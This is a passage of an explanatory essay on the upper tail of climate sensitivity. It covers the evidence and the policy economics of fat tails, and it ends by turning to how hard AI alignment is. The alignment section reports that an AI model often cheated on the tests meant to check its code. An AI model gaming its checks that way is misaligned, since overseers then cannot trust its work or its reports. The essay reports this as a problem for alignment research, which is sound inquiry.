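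| Evidence from the last ice age and a warm period three million years ago | 2.36°C | 3.65°C |
| Feedbacks, mainly from clouds | 2.19°C | 3.3°C |
| Pattern effect and past aerosol cooling | 2.16°C | 3.2°C |

Lewis is right that his prior doesn't explain why his final range is narrower, because it raised the upper limit and widened the range. His changes to the pattern effect and aerosol cooling also contributed little, although they come last in the table and might have had a larger effect if he had made them first. Sherwood had already conceded in the same comment that he and Forest might have been wrong about the pattern effect.

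The dispute is therefore mostly about the physical inputs. Sherwood objected that Lewis adopted the IPCC's newer figures where they lowered ECS but not where they raised it, and that he reduced the feedback from low clouds without making the increase in high-cloud feedback that recent studies suggest. In his final response to the journal's editor, Lewis answered that each revision should be judged by whether it is an improvement, whichever way it moves the result. He accepts that the estimates for clouds and aerosols are quite uncertain, but restoring the 2020 values for both raises his 95% limit only to 3.55°C.

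The largest reduction comes from the second change, which includes multiplying the carbon dioxide forcing by 0.86 for two of the three lines of evidence. Lewis considers this scaling necessary to match the assessment's definition of sensitivity, while Sherwood thinks it creates an inconsistency, and they have not resolved the disagreement. Marvel and Webb (2025), in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, still describe the estimated range as large, despite recent advances in combining the evidence.

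The prior matters most for an observer who, like Kelly and Tan's planner, has only the warming record. With the 2020 assessment's figures for that record, a prior uniform in ECS up to 20°C gives a median of 8.5°C and a 95% limit of 18.6°C. Lewis reports that his prior lowers the median to 4.2°C, but the 95% limit is still 13.7°C because strong aerosol cooling could be hiding a high sensitivity. The limit fell to 6.1°C only after he also revised the inputs, including the aerosol cooling.

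## What has happened to the upper tail since 2005?

Kelly and Tan's simulated planner took the first reading in 2005, and Roe and Baker made their forecast in 2007, so both can now be compared with about twenty years of evidence. The tail has shrunk in that time, though far less than in the simulations. Temperature readings contributed little to this. Most of the evidence against high values comes from the last ice age and from the study of clouds and other feedbacks.

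### The assessed ranges

Up to 2001, the IPCC's ranges were expert judgements that relied heavily on climate models. The average sensitivity of those models was 3.8°C in the 1995 report, 3.5°C in the 2001 report and 3.26°C in the 2007 report (IPCC, 2007). By then researchers were also estimating probabilities from observations, and some of these estimates had very long tails. Reconstructions of temperature in past centuries gave a 5–95% range of 1.2 to 8.6°C. Researchers narrowed this to 1.5 to 6.2°C by combining the reconstructions with evidence from the late twentieth century.

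The 2007 IPCC report gave 2 to 4.5°C as the likely range and said that substantially higher values "cannot be excluded", although they agreed less well with observations. The table compares this with the later assessments. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" for one of at most 10%.

| Assessment | Likely range | High values |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2007 | 2 to 4.5°C | substantially above 4.5°C: cannot be excluded |
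| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | above 6°C: very unlikely |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6 to 3.9°C | above 4.5°C: 7%, or up to 18% under other plausible assumptions |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5 to 4°C | very likely between 2 and 5°C |

The IPCC's 2013 report attached a probability to the far tail. Its *TFE.6, Figure 1*, a chart of the estimates then available, marks everything above 6°C as very unlikely. In other respects, the report looked like a step backwards. Pearce (2013) noted that the lower limit had fallen from 2 to 1.5°C and that the IPCC no longer gave a best estimate because its lines of evidence disagreed. The upper limit did not change.

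In 2021 the IPCC finally lowered the upper end of its likely range from 4.5 to 4°C. It had high confidence in the 2°C lower limit of its very likely range but only medium confidence in the 5°C upper limit. The very likely range covers 90% of the probability, so if the rest is split equally between the two sides, about 5% lies above 5°C.

### Two forecasts against the record

None of these assessments gives probabilities for all three of 4.5, 5 and 6°C, but approximate values can be estimated. Roe and Baker's formula closely fits the main result of Sherwood and colleagues if the feedback factor f has a mean of 0.615 and a standard deviation σf of 0.081. It then gives a median of 3.1°C and a 5–95% range of 2.3 to 4.8°C, close to the published range of 2.3 to 4.7°C. The third row below uses this fit. The last row uses a similar fit to Sherwood and colleagues' least favourable plausible case,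 which starts from a prior uniform in sensitivity.

| | Above 4.5°C | Above 5°C | Above 6°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and Baker's formula, 2007 | 26% | 20% | 12% |
| Kelly and Tan's prior for 2005 | 15% | 11% | 7% |
| Sherwood and colleagues, main result | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| Sherwood and colleagues, uniform prior | about 17% | 10% | 4% |

Roe and Baker's forecast was right about the 2013 report but not the one after it. Their formula has held up better. σf fell from 0.13 to about 0.08, and the probability of a sensitivity between 4.5 and 8°C fell with it, from 20% to 7%. Hannart and colleagues had expected the probability in this range to start falling at about that point. Roe and Armour had also guessed correctly that progress on the tail would come from combining estimates.

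The amount of progress depends on which row of the table one trusts. Sherwood and colleagues say their range is narrower than the 2013 one almost entirely because the low end rose. The 2013 likely range could leave about 17% of the probability above its upper limit of 4.5°C, and their calculation with the uniform prior leaves about the same amount there. A cautious reader could therefore conclude that the probability above 4.5°C hasn't changed since 2013. The probability above 6°C has fallen either way.

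Kelly and Tan's simulations were less accurate. When the true sensitivity was 2.76°C, their planner's probability for values above 4.26°C had fallen below 0.0001% by 2020. The main result of Sherwood and colleagues, published that year, implies a probability of about 10%. That is at least a hundred thousand times higher, even though real scientists could use ice cores and satellite data while the planner observed only temperature.

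Some of this gap could be because the true sensitivity is higher than 2.76°C. If it were 3.5°C, the planner would have needed until about 2028 to exclude the original tail with 99.9% confidence. But most of the gap comes from the planner knowing things that scientists don't, above all the forcing and whether feedbacks stay constant.

### The evidence against high values

Sherwood and colleagues tested how much each kind of evidence mattered by leaving it out and repeating the calculation.

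| Evidence left out | 5% limit | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3°C | 4.7°C |
| Feedback processes | 2.0°C | 5.2°C |
| Warming record | 2.0°C | 4.6°C |
| Warm past climates | 2.2°C | 5.1°C |
| Cold past climates | 2.3°C | 5.1°C |
| All past climates | 2.2°C | 6.4°C |

Leaving out the warming record slightly lowers the upper limit, because the record on its own suggests a sensitivity a little higher than the other evidence does and is compatible with much higher values. The record is more useful for the lower limit, which drops from 2.3 to 2.0°C without it, because a planet with a sensitivity of 1.5°C could hardly have warmed as much as the Earth has.

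The strongest evidence against high values comes from the coldest part of the last ice age, roughly 20,000 years ago. The ice age lasted long enough for the ocean to adjust, so the heat-storage term that complicates modern estimates almost disappears. Dividing the cooling by the forcing then gives the temperature change per watt per square metre, and multiplying that by about 4, the forcing from doubled CO2, gives the sensitivity. If ice sheets, dust and lower greenhouse gases together produced a forcing of −8 watts per square metre and the planet cooled by 5°C, the sensitivity would be 2.5°C. With the same forcing, a planet with a sensitivity of 6°C would have cooled by 12°C, and nobody has found evidence of that much cooling in sediments or ice.

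This argument could fail in two ways. The forcing from dust and ice sheets may have been much weaker than researchers think, so that less total forcing produced the same cooling. Or feedbacks may be weaker in a cold climate than in a warm one, so that the ice age understates how the planet would respond to more carbon dioxide. Past warm periods partly test the second possibility. A high sensitivity would require feedbacks to weaken in the cold without strengthening much in those warmer climates.

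Process evidence means estimating each feedback separately, from satellite observations, detailed cloud models and basic physics. The 2013 assessment could make little use of it. Since then, research, especially on tropical low clouds, has advanced enough for Sherwood and colleagues to treat these estimates as a separate line of evidence, without relying on global climate models for the answer. A sensitivity above 4.5°C would require a stronger total cloud feedback than these studies suggest.

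Global climate models alone have not narrowed the range. Their range of sensitivities widened from 2.1–4.7°C to 1.8–5.6°C between the last two generations of models. Sherwood and colleagues found the models at both extremes much less consistent with the evidence than those in the middle.

The combined evidence against a high climate sensitivity is stronger than any single line of evidence. For sensitivity to exceed 4.5°C, clouds must amplify warming more than expected, the ice-age forcing must be weak or its feedbacks unusual, and something must have held back modern warming. If these conditions are unrelated, they would all have to hold by coincidence.

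### What holds back the warming

Aerosol cooling is one of two factors that could have masked a high sensitivity in the temperature record, because it may have left only a small net forcing to produce the observed warming.

This problem should ease with time. Greenhouse forcing keeps rising while global aerosol forcing, the uncertain part, has levelled off and begun to decline, so it is becoming a smaller share of the total. Aerosols and greenhouse gases also act in different places and at different times, so researchers may eventually be able to separate their effects. But Sherwood and colleagues say that better limits on aerosol forcing have so far been elusive.

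The pattern effect is harder to overcome with longer observation. Climate feedbacks depend on where the ocean warms. The eastern tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean have extensive low clouds that reflect sunlight. These clouds tend to thin out when the water below them warms, which strongly amplifies the warming. Warming in the western tropical Pacific tends to be damped instead, because the planet sheds the extra heat efficiently. In recent decades the western Pacific has warmed strongly while the eastern Pacific and Southern Ocean have cooled, so the Earth has lost more heat per degree of warming than it probably will in the long run.

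Sherwood and colleagues estimated the size of this effect from six model experiments. They judged that the long-run feedback parameter λ is lower than its historical value by 0.5 watts per square metre per degree, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The simple energy-balance calculation for 1750 to 2019 gave a λ of about 1.5 and a sensitivity of 2.6°C. Subtracting 0.5 from λ raises the sensitivity to 3.9°C. An adjustment one standard deviation smaller (0.2) gives 3.0°C, in the middle of Charney's range, and one that is one standard deviation larger (0.8) gives 5.6°C, well above that range.

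These corrections assume that the cool eastern Pacific is temporary. If it is instead a lasting response to carbon dioxide that the models fail to reproduce, the planet has a stabilising feedback that the models lack, and the sensitivity is closer to the uncorrected estimate from past warming. Sherwood and colleagues consider natural variation a strong candidate for the cause but can't rule out a lasting response. Lewis rejects a large pattern effect, and therefore a large correction.

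### Correcting the recent warming rate

In the years before the 2021 IPCC report, several groups thought they had found an upper limit on climate sensitivity using measured warming. They looked only at warming since the 1970s, when global aerosol forcing changed relatively little. Climate models with a high sensitivity tend to warm too fast over this period, so the observed rate seemed to be evidence against them. These groups estimated sensitivity at 2.6 to 2.8°C, with 5–95% ranges lying within 1.5 to 4.1°C.

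Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues first reproduced this result in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming and biased warming-based constraints* (2024). Across 59 models, faster warming between 1981 and 2014 was correlated with higher sensitivity. The observed rate of 0.18°C per decade then implied a sensitivity of 2.7°C, with a range of 1.5 to 3.9°C. But the inference is valid only if the models warm in the same places as the real ocean. The models warm fairly evenly, with some extra warming in the eastern Pacific, whereas the real eastern Pacific cooled.

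Armour and colleagues ran eight models with observed sea-surface temperatures in place of simulated ones. They then calculated each model's effective sensitivity, the eventual warming if the feedbacks of 1981 to 2014 persisted. It averaged 2.1°C, with a range of 1.3 to 3.2°C, close to an estimate of 2.0°C from satellite data. Even the models with high long-run sensitivities fell within that low range. Sensitive and insensitive models differ mostly in their clouds over the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean, so cooling in those regions masks the difference between them.

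Armour and colleagues estimated that with the observed pattern, the eight models would have warmed an average of 0.05 to 0.09°C per decade more slowly, depending on the method. All eight would have come close to the observed rate, and their warming rates would have been hardly related to their sensitivities. The likelihood ratio between a sensitivity of 3°C and one of 5°C would be close to 1. They concluded that recent warming provides very little information about climate sensitivity.

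The corrected rates are estimates of what the models would have done. As a check, Armour and colleagues pushed one complete climate model towards the observed pattern, first by adjusting its southern winds and then by adding meltwater from Antarctica. Both changes lowered its effective sensitivity and slowed its warming. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that models with a sensitivity above about 4°C can produce the observed pattern by themselves. If such planets rarely produce it, the pattern would itself be evidence against high values, and some of the lost constraint would return. (They also cite studies that suggest the reverse, that stronger cloud feedbacks help models reproduce the cooling in the eastern Pacific.)

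This matters more for the IPCC's range than for the 2020 assessment by Sherwood and colleagues. According to Armour and colleagues, the IPCC used the recent warming rate as its strongest evidence for the upper end, though it suspected that the rate was biased low. Armour and colleagues consider that upper end less well supported than it was in 2021. Sherwood and colleagues did not use this kind of evidence, so their range is unaffected.

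### Errors that more readings cannot remove

The pattern effect is an example of structural uncertainty, or uncertainty about whether the model used to interpret the data is right. An error in the model affects every reading in the same direction, so collecting more readings doesn't average it out as it does random errors.

Feeding actual warming into Kelly and Tan's equation shows how serious this can be. Their planner starts with 0.731°C of warming in 2005, and Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* (2026) puts human-induced warming at 1.37°C in 2025. If warming rose in a straight line between those dates, while carbon dioxide went from 36% to about 52% above its pre-industrial level, the planner would put climate sensitivity at about 2.2°C after twenty years. The value the IPCC considers most probable, 3°C, would be more than five standard deviations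 above that estimate.

The planner would have excluded the upper tail, and with it the IPCC's best estimate. The equation omits the deep ocean, aerosols and the pattern effect, so the planner would have treated all the missing warming as evidence of weak feedbacks. If the Earth's true sensitivity were 5°C but these three factors had held temperatures to the same values, the planner would have reached the same conclusion with the same confidence.

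Structural uncertainty also limits how far the warming record can lower the upper bound on sensitivity. Suppose that a perfect record of unlimited length fixed the historical λ exactly, and that subtracting the pattern effect left a long-run λ of 1.3 with an uncertainty of 0.3. The best estimate of sensitivity would be 3.0°C, the 95% limit would be 4.9°C, and the 99.9% limit would be about 10.5°C. More years of the same temperatures would not lower these limits. Researchers would have to learn why the Pacific warmed as it did, or the pattern would have to change in a way that showed why.

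Different kinds of evidence help because they are unlikely to share the same mistake. Sherwood and colleagues considered what would happen if clouds had a strong feedback that nobody had thought of. It should have shown up in the warming record or in past climates, unless a second, unrelated surprise cancelled it. They also replaced many of the bell curves in their calculation with fatter-tailed curves, to allow for larger errors than expected in individual pieces of evidence, and the 95% limit rose only from 4.7 to 4.9°C. These tests allow for separate surprises, but a mistake common to all the evidence could still distort the estimate more.

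### Record warmth and the energy imbalance

2024 broke the record for the warmest year, set in 2023, and was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. Two hot years are weak evidence about climate sensitivity, since El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, can raise the global average for a year or so. The longer trend is better evidence, and Carbon Brief puts the current rate of warming at a record 0.27°C per decade, compared with the 0.18°C that Armour and colleagues used for 1981 to 2014.

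The Earth's energy imbalance has also reached a record. Satellites show that it has grown by roughly 0.4 watts per square metre per decade since the early 2000s. Cleaner air could explain part of this growth, since the planet absorbs more sunlight when there are fewer aerosols. Strong cloud feedback could also explain part of it, and would imply a high sensitivity. Natural variation may have contributed too. We can't distinguish a larger F from a smaller λ using the total alone.

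Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, got further by splitting the imbalance into emitted heat and absorbed sunlight. A warming surface radiates more heat to space, which lowers the imbalance. Warming also melts snow and ice and changes clouds, so the planet absorbs more sunlight, which raises the imbalance. Both trends tend to be strong in sensitive models, where they largely cancel, and weak in models with low sensitivity. The trend in the total imbalance can therefore be the same in either kind of model, and Myhre and colleagues found no clear relation between that trend and climate sensitivity.

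From 2001 to 2023, satellites recorded strong increases in both absorbed sunlight and outgoing heat. All the models with a sensitivity of 2.93°C or below fell outside the satellites' range. Models with a sensitivity of 2.5°C could match the observed sunlight trend only if the warming effect of declining aerosols had been underestimated by at least half. Low-sensitivity models still didn't match the satellite record when they were given the observed sea-surface temperatures, so the pattern effect probably doesn't explain the mismatch.

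This is evidence against low values, but it does not favour 5°C over 3.5°C. Some models with a sensitivity of 4°C or more were close to the satellite trends, and others were far from them. But excluding low values makes every remaining value more probable. In the fit to the 2020 assessment, removing everything below 2.5°C raises the probability of a sensitivity above 4.5°C from 7% to 8%, and removing everything below 2.93°C raises it to 12%.

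The case for the higher cut-off is weaker than the case against values below 2.5°C. It depends on which models happen to exist, and one with a sensitivity of 3.0°C came fairly close to the satellite trends. The satellites also show a larger increase in absorbed sunlight per degree of warming than any of the models. If all the models lack some process that is important for this trend, ranking them by sensitivity may not show how sensitive the Earth is.

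### Hansen's case for a higher value

James Hansen, whose group supplied two of the five model runs that Charney's panel used, argues that the central estimate itself is too low. *Global warming in the pipeline* (Hansen et al., 2023) relies mainly on the last ice age, which newer reconstructions put at about 6 to 7°C colder than the present era, rather than the 5°C or so of many earlier estimates. It derives a sensitivity of 1.2°C per watt per square metre, or 4.8°C for doubled carbon dioxide. In 2025, Hansen and colleagues used recent warming to argue for about 4.5°C. They attributed much of the acceleration in warming to cleaner shipping fuel, and reasoned that such a large effect from removing some aerosols meant aerosols had been offsetting more warming than the IPCC assumed.

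If they are right, the upper tail hasn't shrunk, because the true sensitivity lies in it. But the ice-age figure depends on the forcing as well as the cooling. At 1.2°C per watt per square metre, a cooling of 7°C implies a forcing of about 5.8 watts per square metre. Sherwood and colleagues listed such a weak ice-age forcing among the conditions for a very high sensitivity. With a forcing of 8 watts per square metre, the same cooling gives a sensitivity of 3.5°C.

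The climate scientist Michael Mann replied to the 2023 paper that surface warming had been steady and in line with model predictions. The latest trend makes the claim of steady warming harder to defend, but faster warming doesn't establish a high sensitivity. A decline in aerosols raises the forcing, which would make even a planet with a sensitivity of 3°C warm faster. Hansen's inference depends on the decline in aerosol forcing being unusually large, but Myhre and colleagues found that the models already contain an aerosol trend similar to the observed one, about 0.16 watts per square metre per decade.

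Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024) challenge the ice-age argument in more detail in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*. The pattern effect, which makes modern warming understate sensitivity, makes ice-age cooling overstate it. Ice sheets concentrated the cooling at middle and high latitudes, where feedbacks amplify temperature changes most, so each watt of ice-age forcing changed the planet's temperature more than a watt from carbon dioxide would. Correcting for this gave a sensitivity of 2.4°C from the ice age alone, with a 5–95% range of 1.4 to 5.0°C. Combining this with the other lines of evidence gave 2.9°C, with a range of 2.1 to 4.1°C.

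### The tail in 2026

If that combined range has the shape of Roe and Baker's distribution, only about 3% of the probability lies above 4.5°C. The satellite trends raise that share. Removing values below 2.5°C from the same distribution raises it to about 4%, and removing values below 2.93°C raises it to 7%, the same as in the 2020 assessment. These figures are rough, and the two studies are hard to reconcile, because more than half of the probability in the combined range lies below 2.93°C, where Myhre and colleagues found no model that matched the satellites.

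The tail above 4.5°C has therefore shrunk since 2005, when its probability was 15% in Kelly and Tan's prior and 26% under Roe and Baker's formula. It has probably not grown back much since 2020, although the support for the IPCC's upper limit has weakened. The IPCC has not revised its range since 2021. A sensitivity above 6°C is very improbable. Sherwood and colleagues put its probability at about 1% in their main calculation of 2020 and about 4% in the least favourable case they consider plausible. Without any evidence from past climates, it would exceed 5%. Nobody has excluded 4.5°C at the 99% confidence that Kelly and Tan's planner reached within about five years.

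## Does climate policy need only the exclusion of the tail?

Ruling out the tail quickly is most useful if policy doesn't need the exact value of ECS, and Kelly and Tan argue that it doesn't. In their model, nearly all the extra caution that uncertainty justifies comes from the possibility of very high values. Once the planner has rejected those values, the best emissions policy is almost the same as if ECS were known. But this result depends on how steeply damage rises with temperature, how easily the planner can make up for early emissions, and how much uncertainty remains about the central value.

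### The dismal theorem

Much of the economic concern about the tail goes back to Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Under the assumptions of his dismal theorem, if the distribution of possible losses has a fat tail, the amount a society should pay to avoid a catastrophe has no limit short of everything it has.

The argument relies on an extra unit of consumption being worth more to people the poorer they are. Suppose that every further 5°C of warming halves consumption, and that each halving makes an extra unit four times as valuable. Between 20 and 40°C, the value of an extra unit rises 256-fold. If the probability density falls with the square of the temperature, it drops only to a quarter of its initial value over that range. The product keeps growing at higher temperatures, so the expected value of an extra unit is infinite.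 With a bell curve, the probabilities would eventually fall faster than the values rise, and the expected value would be finite.

A fat tail for ECS does not by itself have a large effect on climate policy. In his 2011 article, Weitzman explained that policy depends on the tail of the final welfare loss, which is also affected by damages, risk aversion and discounting. A formula that economists commonly used at the time put the damage from 10°C of warming at 19% of output. If the economy grew by 2% a year for two centuries, this damage would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, which is equivalent to lowering the growth rate from 2% to 1.9%. With damages this mild, even a fat tail would change policy little, but Weitzman found such figures unconvincing at high temperatures.

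### A cap on possible warming

Costello, Neubert, Polasky and Solow replied in 2010 that infinite warming is physically impossible. Conte and Kelly report that Costello and colleagues cut off the distribution at various points between 20 and 50°C and found that society should pay 3 to 5% of its consumption to eliminate all climate damage. This amount was finite and depended little on where the cutoff was.

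However, their calculation assumed that 11°C of warming would cost only 20% of output. Weitzman objected that 10 to 20°C might destroy the planet as we know it, in which case a cap at 20°C would exclude hardly any of the danger. He also argued that a cap replaces infinity with a large number that may depend on obscure details of the cap. Newbold and Daigneault found a similar dependence when they set a floor under consumption. According to Conte and Kelly, society should pay 10% of its consumption if the floor is 0.5% of the current level, and 99% if the floor is a ten-millionth of the current level.

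Policy may not need such precision. Conte and Kelly note that eliminating carbon emissions would cost about 7.4% of world output in DICE, a widely used economic model of climate change. Any willingness to pay more than that leads to much the same advice as an infinite one, which is to cut emissions to zero. The choice of cap therefore matters most when it changes whether willingness to pay exceeds 7.4% of output.

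In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus, who developed DICE, says the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

### Emissions with and without learning

Kelly and Tan adopted a cap and asked how much a planner should insure against the tail. They measured insurance by how far the planner cuts emissions below the level that would be best if ECS were known. The table shows these cuts for a true ECS of 2.76°C. The discount factor is the weight the planner gives to welfare one year later. At 0.95, welfare a century away gets about 0.6% of the weight of welfare today, and at 0.97 it gets about 4.8%.

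| Discount factor and planner | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, no learning | 38.3% | 46.3% | 48.2% | 48.0% |
| 0.95, learning | 19.3% | 7.7% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.97, no learning | 47.3% | 46.3% | 45.3% | 44.6% |
| 0.97, learning | 35.6% | 1.5% | 0.3% | −0.1% |

Both planners begin with the same beliefs in 2005, but the one who expects to learn can cut more later and so initially cuts emissions half as much as the other. After 16 years, that planner's emissions are within about 1% of their level under certainty, long before learning is complete. Uncertainty initially raises the optimal carbon tax by $22.94 per ton without learning and by $8.84 with learning.

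The prospect of learning removes only a quarter of the initial insurance for the more patient planner, whose discount factor is 0.97, compared with half when the factor is 0.95. Kelly and Tan explain that a patient planner would want large cuts under a wide range of possible findings, and so has less reason to wait. After the first few years, however, the more patient planner's emissions approach the certainty level faster than the other's. Faster learning can't be the reason, since the tail holds 1.4% of the probability in 2010 for the more patient planner and 1.3% for the less patient one.

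Hwang, Reynès and Tol found a similar result with another model in *The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed risk* (2017). In their model, learning lowers the effort a planner should make to cut emissions, and lowers it most when the tail would otherwise have the largest effect. Conte and Kelly explain that feedbacks raise the temperature more slowly in this model than in Kelly and Tan's. The planner takes longer to learn but can still adjust policy.

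### Time to correct course

The insurance can be smaller only if the planner can act on bad news in time. Nordhaus thought this was possible. According to Kelly and Tan, he argued that severe climate change should be evident in the data within about 50 years, which leaves time to reduce greenhouse gas concentrations.

Weitzman thought greenhouse gases stay in the air too long for us to wait and see how bad the problem is. Waiting makes sense for a pollutant like sulfur dioxide, which clears quickly once emissions stop. He cited a study by Solomon and colleagues, which estimated that if all emissions stopped, about 70% of the carbon dioxide in excess of the pre-industrial level would remain after a century and about 40% after a thousand years. If the concentration peaked at 800 parts per million, compared with 280 before industrialization, it would still be about 650 a century later.

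Kelly and Tan's results support Nordhaus, even for an ECS of 5°C. A planner who knew this value from the start would cut emissions by 52.4% in the first year. The learning planner cuts them by only 19.3% and so emits about 70% more than is ideal. But the planner's emissions come within 1.1% of the ideal path after 17 years, then stay 0.6 to 0.7% below it to make up for the early excess. (The working paper's introduction puts this period of compensation at 53 years, and its results section at about 250.)

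This correction is easier in their model than it would be on Weitzman's figures. In the model, 0.83% of the excess greenhouse gas leaves the atmosphere each year, so 43% remains after a century and almost none after a thousand years. The excess from the planner's early mistakes largely disappears on its own within a few generations, while on Solomon's figures much of it would last for many centuries. A more realistic carbon cycle would strengthen the case for early cuts, though Kelly and Tan's results don't show by how much.

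### How slowly extreme warming arrives

The ocean also affects how much time there is. Roe and Bauman (2012), in *Climate sensitivity*, point out that the climate's adjustment time grows roughly with the square of ECS. If a planet with an ECS of 1.5°C needs 50 years to complete a given fraction of its warming, one with an ECS of 15°C needs 5,000 years.

Bauman, an economist, explained on his website that a planet with an ECS of 4°C reaches 1°C of warming sooner than a planet with an ECS of 2°C, but takes longer to reach its own final temperature. At any finite date, the heat accumulated by then limits the warming, so the temperature distribution for that date has no fat tail in the strict sense.

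Roe and Bauman simulated a sudden doubling of carbon dioxide. Even on the most extreme planet they considered, where feedbacks were strong enough for runaway warming, the temperature took about 250 years to rise by 6°C. They calculated that people today should give up less than 1% of their consumption to avoid all the damage, even with a steep damage function that halves consumption at 6°C and removes 99% of it at 12°C. With growth of 2% a year, people 250 years from now would be 141 times as rich as today without climate damage, and still 66 times as rich on the extreme planet. In this framework, the present generation therefore has little reason to make sacrifices for them.

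The answer changes if emissions continue unchecked through this century. Median warming in 2100 would then be 4°C, with a range of about 3 to 8°C. Willingness to pay is 0.3% of consumption with the mild damage function and about 40% with the steep one. Roe and Bauman conclude that uncertainty about damages and economic growth matters more than the fat tail of ECS. They acknowledge that high values of ECS contribute to the 40%, so excluding moderately high values would still be useful. Excluding 15°C would make little difference, because that much warming could not happen soon enough to affect the calculation.

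The ocean's slow warming somewhat weakens Weitzman's point about carbon dioxide. Suppose ECS is 10°C and emissions stop when the concentration reaches twice its pre-industrial level. On Solomon's figures, the warming that the remaining gas would eventually cause falls from 10°C to 7.7°C after a century and 4.9°C after a thousand years. The planet is still far from equilibrium when the decline begins, so it never reaches 10°C of warming. It could still warm by several degrees, and observers would have to recognize the high ECS before then, although high values are slow to confirm.

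### What the planner still has to know

In the simulations with a moderate ECS, most of the uncertainty about the centre disappears along with the tail. Kelly and Tan attribute the convergence of policy to the loss of the tail, but their simulations don't separate that effect from the effect of reduced uncertainty about the centre. A clearer test would remove the tail and leave the rest of the distribution as wide as before.

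Their own figures show that a wide central range can matter a great deal. If the planner knows that ECS is 2°C, the best policy cuts emissions by less than 1% at first and never by more than 1.5%. If ECS is known to be 5°C, the best cut starts at 52.4% and eventually reaches 72.2%. These two values are the ends of the IPCC's 2021 very likely range. A planner who knew only that ECS is not above 5°C would have to choose a compromise, which could be far from the best policy for the true value.

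Ruling out the tail can remove most of the reason to cut emissions beyond what the best estimate of ECS requires, but whether it does depends on how steeply damage rises with warming. Wagner and Zeckhauser compare an even chance of 2 or 4°C with a certain 3°C. The uncertainty raises expected damage by about 10% under the mild damage function that Roe and Bauman used and by about 70% under their steep one, although both outcomes are far from the tail.

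### Thresholds, other unknowns and delay

Kelly and Tan acknowledge that their model has no irreversible thresholds, such as the collapse of an ocean current. With such a threshold, they expect the planner to be more cautious and to benefit less from learning, because the planner may be unable to undo the effect of emitting too much. They cite a 2004 study by Keller, Bolker and Bradford, which found that slow learning combined with an uncertain threshold justifies significant early cuts. Ruling out high ECS values doesn't remove this danger, because a planet with an ECS of 3°C could also cross a threshold.

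ECS is also the planner's only unknown, and Kelly and Tan say it is unclear how much additional unknowns would delay rejecting the tail. If rejection takes decades, the planner has to keep the extra cuts that insure against the tail for longer, and should probably make them larger at the start. Conte and Kelly describe a 2015 study by Bistline in which the size of the extra early cuts depended on when learning would resolve the uncertainty. If the planner learns slowly, the best initial cut may therefore be closer to Kelly and Tan's 38% than to their 19%.

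The planner also has to allow for the model being wrong. Suppose the tail has a probability of 0.1% under a model, but there is a 10% chance that the model is so flawed that the tail's probability is still the original 15%. The overall probability is then about 1.6%, sixteen times the model's figure. Weitzman made the related argument that if a policymaker gives equal credence to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed analysis, the best policy should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because underestimating a catastrophe does far more harm than overestimating it.

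Finally, Kelly and Tan's planner resets emissions every year and responds to each new temperature reading at once. Governments act more slowly because they have to replace power stations and agree on who pays. In the model, if ECS is known to be 5°C, the best policy keeps greenhouse gas concentrations from rising more than 55% above the pre-industrial level. The simulated planner starts in 2005, with 19 percentage points left before that limit. The rise in carbon dioxide since then has used up about 16 of them, so if observers established today that ECS is 5°C, governments would have only about 3 left.

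## What would the worst case of AI alignment difficulty be?

Kelly and Tan suggested that fat tails in other fields might also shrink quickly, provided that they come from ignorance about something fixed. One possible case is the difficulty of AI alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Developers shape a modern AI model's goals indirectly, by training a neural network on a vast amount of text and then rewarding the behaviour they like, so the result can differ from what they wanted. Jan Leike, who leads a team working on such problems at the AI company Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on the tests meant to check its code.

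People can catch this kind of cheating by reading the code, but they may not be able to if the system is more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. Alignment difficulty is the amount and kind of work needed to make such advanced systems reliably pursue what their developers intend.

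### A quantity without a unit

Alignment difficulty has no agreed unit. Climate scientists measure sensitivity in degrees, so they agree on what 5°C means even if they disagree about how likely it is.

Effort is an obvious measure of difficulty. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), an online essay, compares problems by person-years of work, using rough figures mostly from language models. It estimates that making steam engines safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years over two centuries, and that rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme took about 3.5 million. Mathematicians have put 3,000 to 6,000 person-years into P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. The essay's guess for the total needed to settle it is 6,000 to 60,000.

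Measured in person-years, P versus NP is about as hard as steam engine safety and roughly a hundred times easier than Apollo, which can't be right. The American government could speed up Apollo by spending more and hiring more people, but P versus NP may need a new idea. Alignment research has taken somewhere between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years so far. If it also needs a new idea, that number is little help in judging how much work remains.

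Asking whether the tail is fat makes no sense without a unit, because the same beliefs can look fat-tailed or thin-tailed depending on how far apart someone places the levels of difficulty. Tail mass still makes sense, because it needs only a threshold. That threshold has to be a true-or-false condition, such as "no existing training method works on systems more capable than people", rather than a number.

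People also set different standards for success. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) said he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, as long as it completed some decisive feat of engineering. He thought even that was beyond current methods. Leike argues that people need only build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and trustworthy enough to do the rest of the work of aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Someone who calls alignment nearly hopeless and someone who calls it tractable may therefore be talking about different systems, and both could be right.

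### Three scales

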